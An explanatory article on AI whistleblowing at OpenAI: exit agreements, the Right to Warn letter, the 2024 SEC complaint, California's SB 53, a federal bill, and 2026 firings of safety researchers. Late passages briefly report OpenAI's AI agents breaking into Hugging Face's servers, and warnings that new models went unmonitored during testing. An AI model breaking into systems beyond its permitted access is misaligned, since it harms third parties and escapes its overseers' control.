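# The 2024 SEC complaint against OpenAI and the other AI whistleblowing of that year

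## Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation and OpenAI's exit agreements

In June 2024 the Washington law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), acting for anonymous whistleblowers, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investor-protection laws. The firm alleged that OpenAI's contracts illegally deterred staff from reporting to federal authorities. The number of whistleblowers is not public. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn (2024), referred only to "one or more employees or former employees" in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*.

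The dispute was about what people may say after signing a contract with an AI company. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing a company's confidential information, and most technology companies use one. Someone who has signed only an NDA may still call OpenAI reckless in a newspaper if they reveal no secrets. A non-disparagement clause forbids any criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI's exit agreement, the document it asked departing employees to sign, contained both, and press reports often call the whole package "the NDA". The agreement got its force from vested equity, a stake in the company that an employee has already earned.

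The complaint came late in a run of events that took about three months:

- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and refused to sign the exit agreement.
- 17 May: the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, made the terms of the agreement public.
- 23 May: OpenAI wrote to former employees, releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses.
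- 4 June: thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, with free legal advice from the Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig.
- June: KKC filed the complaint with the SEC.
- 1 July: KKC sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler.
- 13 July: The Washington Post (2024) reported on that letter, having obtained a copy from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

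The complaint has stayed confidential. KKC said in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that the complaint's details and the identity of KKC's clients had to remain confidential. There is no public evidence that Kokotajlo was one of those clients.

### Why Kokotajlo left, and what he would not sign

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022. He spent two years on its governance and safety teams, focusing on forecasting, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps AI company insiders find legal advice. He announced his departure on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. His profile there, quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, gave his reason for leaving OpenAI as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI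 exists to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which it describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

Kokotajlo gave a fuller account in June. He had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and in his view it never did. He also told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". He said Altman had claimed to agree, but that little had changed.

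As Kokotajlo was leaving, OpenAI sent him the exit agreement. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more to them than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical, and the company accepted his decision.

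None of this was in his April posts. It came out on 11 May, when another LessWrong user asked how much he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked to clarify, he confirmed that they had given up $85 for every $15 they kept. According to AIWI, news outlets later put the sum at about $1.7 million to $2 million. At the lower figure, the family would have kept roughly $300,000.

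Kokotajlo had no particular revelation to make. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company in future, was not yet sure what he would want to say, and was a bit scared of media attention. Even after refusing the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined, so he could say that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly but could not publish its confidential documents to prove it.

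### The other departures

Kokotajlo was one of several safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, and the others' public statements varied widely. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led that team with Jan Leike, and both resigned in mid-May. In a friendly farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Days later, on 17 May, he explained that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

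OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, also of the Superalignment team, officially for leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document with the sensitive parts removed, and that the company had told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about its weak security. This is only his account. He also said that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused. Unlike Kokotajlo, he did not yet own the equity at stake, because he lost his job shortly before his first equity was due to vest.

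Fortune (2024), which interviewed Kokotajlo, reported that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo did not think those who left had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", he said.

In May, outsiders could not tell whether Sutskever's warm words and Saunders's "no comment" reflected what each man thought or what each had signed, because the exit agreement barred those who signed it from admitting that it existed.

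### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI, like many start-ups, gave its employees much of their pay as equity, which they held as units in a holding company. Under the holding company's incorporation documents, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a "general release" within 60 days. Vox reported this on 22 May, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked papers. In a general release, a departing employee normally agrees not to sue over anything that has already happened, and someone who read the clause on joining might well have expected no more than that. The release that arrived years later was a long contract that also included the NDA and the non-disparagement clause.

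A contract generally needs "consideration", something of value that each side gives the other. OpenAI gave employees equity they had already earned in return for their silence. A court might well have found that insufficient to make the agreement binding, but an employee would have had to risk losing the equity to find out.

Piper, who had seen the agreement, reported that it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the NDA breached it. An employee who signed and later broke the terms could also lose their equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, reproduced the non-disparagement clause, which covered derogatory statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI’s reputation". This is a little narrower than a ban on all criticism, and a private complaint to a friend might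 not have breached it. But the sentence makes no exception for statements that are true or based on what OpenAI itself has published.

OpenAI's incorporation documents allowed 60 days to sign the exit agreement, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A second asked for two more weeks and got an email saying that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Seven days left little time to find a lawyer, though millions of dollars might depend on the advice. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

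Most people signed. One who refused and hired a lawyer received a second set of documents, which replaced the warning that he might lose his units with a warning that he could not take part in "future tender events or other liquidity opportunities" unless he signed. Because OpenAI was private, its employees could in practice turn their units into money only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. The incorporation documents gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part. A former employee excluded from every tender offer would still own the equity but might never receive any money for it.

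When asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson did not withdraw the threat, but said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they went to work and that the company did not expect that to change.

### What Altman knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company took this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

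On 18 May, Altman acknowledged on Twitter that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", said that OpenAI had never used it, and apologised. He wrote that he was embarrassed because "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

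OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled any equity may well be true. It is consistent with Kokotajlo's case, because he resigned in April and his 60 days had not run out when the story broke. It would also be true if former employees kept their equity but could not sell it. But the threat of cancellation can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to believe. The incorporation documents that Vox published are dated 10 April 2023 and carry three signatures, all Altman's. They contain the 60-day clause, the power over tender offers, and a clause allowing OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismisses to zero. Kwon signed a separation letter telling the person leaving that they must sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Altman's signatures show that, a year earlier, he had personally approved documents giving OpenAI the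 power to cancel equity. They do not prove that he knew about it, because chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted his signature.

At least one former employee has since accused Altman of lying. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, stated in an accompanying declaration that Altman had "directly lied" to staff about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and his part in them, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration is one person's testimony, and no court has ruled on the claim.

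### The release of May 2024

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the first report, according to AIWI, which cites a later interview with the journalist. Altman apologised the next day, but offered signatories little more than an invitation to contact him if they were worried. Five days later, on 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Under those terms, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had been prepared to lose.

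The company also said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Former employees with mutual clauses, in which the company also promised not to disparage them, remained bound, which is why Bloomberg referred to a majority of past employees rather than all of them. The release did not affect ordinary confidentiality duties. Vox noted that, as of 22 May, OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from tender offers for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

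It is unclear how many people received the release. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed the exit agreements, and counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The rest may have received the same message and seen no reason to announce it. Saunders went on to sign the Right to Warn letter under his own name that June, and in September he testified to the US Senate that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe.

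OpenAI announced in May that it was dropping the non-disparagement clauses, before KKC filed the complaint with the SEC, so the complaint cannot have caused the change. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage came first, and Kwon maintained that the company had already begun making its own fixes. When the complaint became public in July, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post that the company had "already made important changes" to its departure process. The whistleblowers still wanted the SEC to act on the old contracts, because they might have kept employees from reporting information to the government.

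## The Right to Warn letter and Lawrence Lessig's role

By the end of May 2024 most former OpenAI employees could criticise the company again, but they still could not reveal its confidential information. On 4 June thirteen people challenged this restriction in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, and four of those six still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

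Press accounts of the signatories vary. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, described them all as former employees and counted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among them. But Hinton endorsed the letter without signing it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two other leading AI researchers. According to AIWI, the Associated Press identified the co-organisers as Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, who had worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021.

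The signatories wrote that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. That left current and former employees "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But broad confidentiality agreements allowed those employees to raise their concerns only with the company, which might itself be the problem.

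The letter's central legal claim was that whistleblower law offered little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". An employee who might be protected for reporting fraud could have no protection for reporting that a lawful AI system was dangerous.

### The four principles

The signatories did not ask for a new law. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

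The letter's first principle would commit a company not to make or enforce non-disparagement clauses or other agreements that forbid risk-related criticism. The company also could not punish critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling" and would also cover excluding critics from tender offers. A company could still forbid former employees from disparaging its pay or office politics.

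Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees would not have to take the company's word that it could not identify them.

The third principle calls for "a culture of open criticism". Under it, staff could take their concerns to any of those bodies or to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. For example, an employee could tell a reporter that safety testing was rushed, but could not hand over the code.

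The fourth principle goes furthest. A company would not retaliate against people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signatories attached conditions to this:

- Nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.
- Once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first.
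- Until such a process exists, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. The principle would protect almost nobody if the company decided, but letting each employee decide would require the company to trust all of them with its secrets.

### Lessig's representation and arguments

Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which promotes public access to copyrighted work, and had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents about the platform's harms. After Vox published its story in May, Lessig offered to represent Kokotajlo free of charge. Kokotajlo accepted and told others who contacted him, "here's a good lawyer, you should get in touch". The week after the letter came out, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he had 15 clients, all former OpenAI employees, up from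 ten a week earlier. Only seven former OpenAI employees had signed the letter, so some of his clients had not.

Lessig argued that California law treats vested options as wages, so a company cannot take them back when an employee leaves or require the employee to sign a non-disparagement agreement to receive them. On this view, Kokotajlo could keep the options he had earned and speak freely about OpenAI, as long as he kept its secrets. Lessig thought this was "pretty clear" and expected the company to eventually agree.

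If Lessig was right, OpenAI had no right to threaten employees' equity, regardless of whether a court would have enforced the exit agreement. But he made an exception for employees who had agreed to further restrictions, as most of those who left OpenAI had. OpenAI's staff also held units rather than ordinary stock options, and it is unclear whether a court would have treated the two alike. OpenAI withdrew the threat before any court had to decide.

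The wage argument also did not address the confidentiality terms that employees had signed on joining. For that, Lessig wanted a right to warn. He said that former employees needed the freedom "to identify risks that are not being appropriately dealt with", and AIWI records that he compared such a right to having fire alarms in schools. The comparison suits the letter's complaint about the law, since a pupil who smells smoke can pull the alarm without showing that someone broke the building code. It suits the fourth principle less well, because a school recovers from a false alarm within an hour, while a company cannot make a published secret confidential again.

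Lessig named litigation and legislation as ways to secure this freedom. He said his clients might have to sue OpenAI to protect their right to criticise it, though he hoped the company would make this unnecessary. His clients still worried about liability after Altman's apology. Lessig declined to say how much risk Kokotajlo was taking by giving interviews.

### How OpenAI and others replied

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the principles. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call*. The hotline was about two months old and the committee about a week old. Neither was what the signatories had asked for. OpenAI board members and safety leaders ran the committee,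 and the hotline sent complaints to the company itself, where the signatories said complaints already stalled. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the non-disparagement clauses. But he wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" for disclosing information, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

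Casey Newton, co-host of The New York Times's podcast Hard Fork, told Kokotajlo that the warnings were not reaching ordinary people, who used ChatGPT and had "trouble understanding how this is going to end the world". When pressed for examples of recklessness at OpenAI, Kokotajlo was vague and said that his confidentiality terms made details "tricky", which was the situation the signatories were complaining about. But he also said that public information was enough to understand the dangers of AGI without OpenAI's secrets. If so, the freedom to criticise matters much more than the freedom to publish secrets, and the fourth principle is the least urgent of the four.

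A commentary in TheWrap, *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble*, offered a different explanation for why the people leaving OpenAI had not revealed a secret, unsafe breakthrough. It said they had not seen one, but feared that the company, as it then operated, might overlook future dangers. That fear is reasonable, but it is difficult to document and proved difficult to write into law.

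The companies changed some of their practices. In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation and tells staff that they may report to government agencies. AIWI has reviewed the policy and doubts that its protections against retaliation are legally binding. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. In the January 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero.

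### California's SB 53

The letter was largely correct that existing whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), by Bullock and Arnold of the legal research group LawAI, identifies California's general whistleblower statute as the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies, but that statute covers only reports of lawbreaking.

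They gave the hypothetical example of a company whose own tests show that its new model, with some coaxing, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. Because it is unclear whether any of this is illegal, an employee who confidentially gave the results to a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired them.

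Federal employees, however, can report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, but New York's goes further.

California narrowed the gap in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law built on a report by experts Newsom had convened, which referred to the Right to Warn group's demands. SB 53 protects employees who report a developer's activities that they reasonably believe pose a serious danger, even if those activities are legal. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers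 must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, which is part of what the signatories asked for in their second principle.

But the danger has to come from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattacks, which cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, would fall well short of that threshold unless they also endangered that many people.

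AIWI counts SB 53's shift of the burden of proof towards the employer among the law's strengths. The shift matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her firing. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders have almost no way of telling who is right.

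The law also leaves out many employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers the same danger may have to rely on the older statute.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

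A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would set a lower threshold for protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI, and of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect reports of a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or cost, so the cyberattack example would probably qualify.

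Current and former employees and contractors could take such information to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a manager if they reasonably believed it showed a violation or a security lapse. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not ruled within 180 days, could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful claimant would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and damages including legal fees. These rights could not be waived by contract, and employers could not force the dispute into arbitration first.

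That ban on waivers would have overridden OpenAI's exit agreement wherever it kept someone from reporting to the government, but not where it kept them from talking to a newspaper. Bullock and Arnold pointed out that the bill does not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably does not protect "fears of highly speculative future harms". They defended these limits, arguing that a broader law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors.

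Sayidali and colleagues are more optimistic about the wording, noting that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before a federal employee may report a "substantial and specific" danger. But the danger must still be specific, so a general loss of confidence like Kokotajlo's would probably not qualify.

The National Whistleblower Center and 21 other organisations signed a letter backing the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page showed no Senate action since the bill was sent to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. Bill Sponsor's page of the same name showed no progress on the companion bill in the House either.

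In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried another route, offering nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists a long run of amendments to that bill, with numbers just below theirs, as "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate this means that a senator has filed an amendment and may call it up later, not that anyone has debated it.

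By September the window for Congress to act on AI before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut", Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. As of December 2026 there is no public record of either chamber voting on the bill, or of the amendment becoming law. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

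### OpenAI's dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told The Wall Street Journal that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Press reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, but OpenAI did not say what they had shared. On 9 October, it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

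The researchers dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Korbak said he was told that he was losing his job over the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
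- Balesni had been working on a commitment between AI companies to keep their systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

Critics accused OpenAI of hypocrisy. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, noted that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with independent evaluators. Two days later, the company fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. A company can work with evaluators and still insist on deciding what they see, so the accord and the firings don't quite contradict each other. But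 if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished him for contacts it had assigned to him.

The fourth principle would not settle the case even if OpenAI had adopted it. It concerns people who make confidential information public, and the researchers say they never gave any to outsiders. The conduct OpenAI alleges is milder than what the signatories wanted to protect. Even so, Bullock, who had supported the federal bill, would not defend such conduct in principle. He said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there "probably shouldn't be" one, but he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

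On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took the researchers' side in a letter to Altman about his decision to fire "apparent whistleblowers", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of the safety group Redwood Research. That setting does not show that anyone passed on a secret, though it may look suspicious, and it may have erased the evidence that would clear the researchers.

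The Democrats also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times, which they cited, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They gave him until 13 November to explain what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them.

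## The complaint to the SEC and what followed

The Right to Warn signatories objected that whistleblower law mostly covers reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. KKC's clients avoided that problem by reporting OpenAI's contracts, which they believed were illegal.

Press accounts often conflate three documents from the summer of 2024. The first is the June complaint, to which KKC attached OpenAI's agreements as evidence. The second is a seven-page letter that Kohn sent to Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, on 1 July, urging the SEC to act. The third is The Washington Post's report of 13 July, *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

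KKC itself blurred the difference between the complaint and the letter by announcing a "leaked" complaint. Only the letter had become public, and "leaked" is imprecise even for the letter. Whistleblowers had given it to Grassley's office, which then shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The public knows about the complaint only from the letter and Kohn's statements.

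The complaint seems to have been broader than the letter. Kohn said it asked the SEC to investigate both the NDAs and "the underlying issues or misconduct" that employees may have been too intimidated to disclose. KKC has not revealed what those issues were.

The Washington Post quoted "one of the whistleblowers", which implies at least two, though KKC has not confirmed this. There is no public evidence that any of them signed the Right to Warn letter.

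### The firm's record and the KBR case

KKC represents whistleblowers and, by its own account, has opposed illegal NDAs since 1988. It filed the first successful SEC case against a restrictive NDA. KBR, a Houston engineering company, settled that case in 2015. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement under which they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC (2015) announced that KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording without admitting or denying the charges.

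The SEC fined KBR because its blanket ban might discourage people from reporting, although the SEC knew of nobody whom KBR had actually stopped. KBR was willing to fix the statement, but it still had to pay the fine and try to contact the employees who had signed it.

Kohn relied heavily on this case. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI's contracts kept a particular employee from going to the SEC, and by July 2024 the company had already dropped its non-disparagement clauses. If the SEC followed the KBR case, neither fact would protect OpenAI from liability.

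### What Rule 21F-17(a) forbids

KBR had broken Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the agency's whistleblower programme. The rule prohibits "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), this includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact.

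The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A researcher who thought a model was dangerous would have to connect the danger to investors, for example by showing that the company had misled them about it. But an NDA that forbids talking to anyone can break the rule even if its drafters never thought about securities law, because it also forbids talking to the SEC.

Being a private company did not exempt OpenAI from the rule. Legal Dive noted that in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, also a private company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, so OpenAI's employees could not sue under it, and the complaint would have no legal effect unless the agency acted.

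### The four alleged violations

Kohn first alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. He cited the security company Brink's, which from 2015 to 2019 required thousands of new employees a year to promise not to give confidential information to any third party without written approval. Shortly after the KBR settlement, Brink's added damages of $75,000 for breaking the agreement. The SEC (2022) announced that Brink's paid $400,000 and agreed to tell past and present staff that they could go to the SEC. The Brink's agreement restricted the disclosure of information, while OpenAI's clause restricted criticism, but a report to the SEC that a company has misled its investors would usually involve both.

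The second allegation was that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Besides KBR and Brink's, Kohn cited two other cases here:

- BlueLinx, a building-products distributor, made departing employees choose between identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. It paid $265,000, according to KMK Law's *SEC Continues to Pursue Enforcement Actions*.
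- Guggenheim Securities, a financial firm, also settled with the SEC. Its compliance manual forbade staff to contact any regulator without approval from its legal or compliance department, although its code of conduct let them report possible violations to the government.

A consent requirement can silence people even if the company would always agree, because asking for permission reveals who the whistleblower is. At OpenAI, the person asking might also have risked losing vested equity. Kohn told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. But federal law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government to report a suspected crime.

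In *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, Nicodemus reported a related allegation that employees had to notify OpenAI of their communications with regulators. In 2023, the SEC had charged the games company Activision Blizzard over a similar requirement. Activision's $35 million settlement also covered its handling of complaints about workplace misconduct, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for such a requirement alone.

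Third, Kohn objected that OpenAI made the agreements confidential. If a contract breaks securities law, the contract is the evidence, so an employee who may not disclose it cannot easily report the violation. Kohn cited J.P. Morgan Securities, which asked hundreds of clients to sign confidential releases when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact the agency on their own initiative. The firm paid $18 million, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The rule protects employees, such as OpenAI's, as well as clients.

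The last allegation was that OpenAI made employees give up whistleblower awards. When a tip leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. BlueLinx's agreements had also contained such a waiver. Kohn also cited the insurer Health Net, the asset manager BlackRock, the bank HomeStreet and the streaming company Gaia. Health Net had expressly allowed former employees to give the SEC information, but not to accept a reward for it.

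The allegation about award waivers is the easiest of the four to dispute, because someone who has waived an award can still report. The Texas Lawbook questioned whether BlueLinx and Health Net had broken the rule, since the SEC did not accuse either company of taking any action to stop a report. The SEC argues that a waiver removes a reason to report, because Congress created the awards to encourage people to come forward.

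No court has ruled on the point. Every company the SEC has accused of breaking the rule has settled, as the law firm Troutman pointed out in *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). Kohn's precedents show what the SEC regards as illegal and what companies will pay to end a case, but not that OpenAI would lose if it fought one.

Many of the payments were small. In settlements the SEC announced in September 2024, seven companies paid between $19,500 and $1.39 million each, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*. The penalties against KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's were all too low to earn a whistleblower an award, so Kohn's clients could not count on making money from their complaint.

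### The remedies, and the link to AI safety

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to do four things:

- make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance, investor or other agreement that contained an NDA;
- make it tell all past and current employees about its violations, and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously;
- fine it for each improper agreement;
- direct it to repair the "chilling effect" of its past practices.

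None of this would have required OpenAI to change how it tested or released its models. Kohn connected the contracts to AI safety through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order described AI as both promising and dangerous and called for a "society-wide effort" to develop it safely. Kohn argued that insiders are best placed to notice the dangers, so the government could not carry out the order while contracts kept them from talking to officials. By his reasoning, enforcing an investor-protection rule would also help make AI safe.

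The argument is sensible as policy, but Kohn overstated its legal force when he wrote that the order "requires nothing less" than aggressive SEC enforcement. The SEC is an independent agency, and the order only encouraged such agencies to consider using their powers against AI risks. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not affect Rule 21F-17(a) or the allegations about the contracts, but the SEC no longer has a presidential order encouraging it to consider acting on AI risks.

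Kohn also asked the SEC to check that nobody at OpenAI had broken a criminal law against retaliation. Under that law, anyone who deliberately punishes a person for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime faces up to ten years in prison. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI broke this law.

### The letters from Congress

Members of Congress sent Altman three letters within four weeks of the Washington Post story. The first, dated 22 July and published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), came from four Democratic senators and one independent. Most of its twelve questions concerned safety testing and cybersecurity. In two, the senators asked whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would remove any other contract terms that could penalise critics, such as its power to exclude them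 from tender offers.

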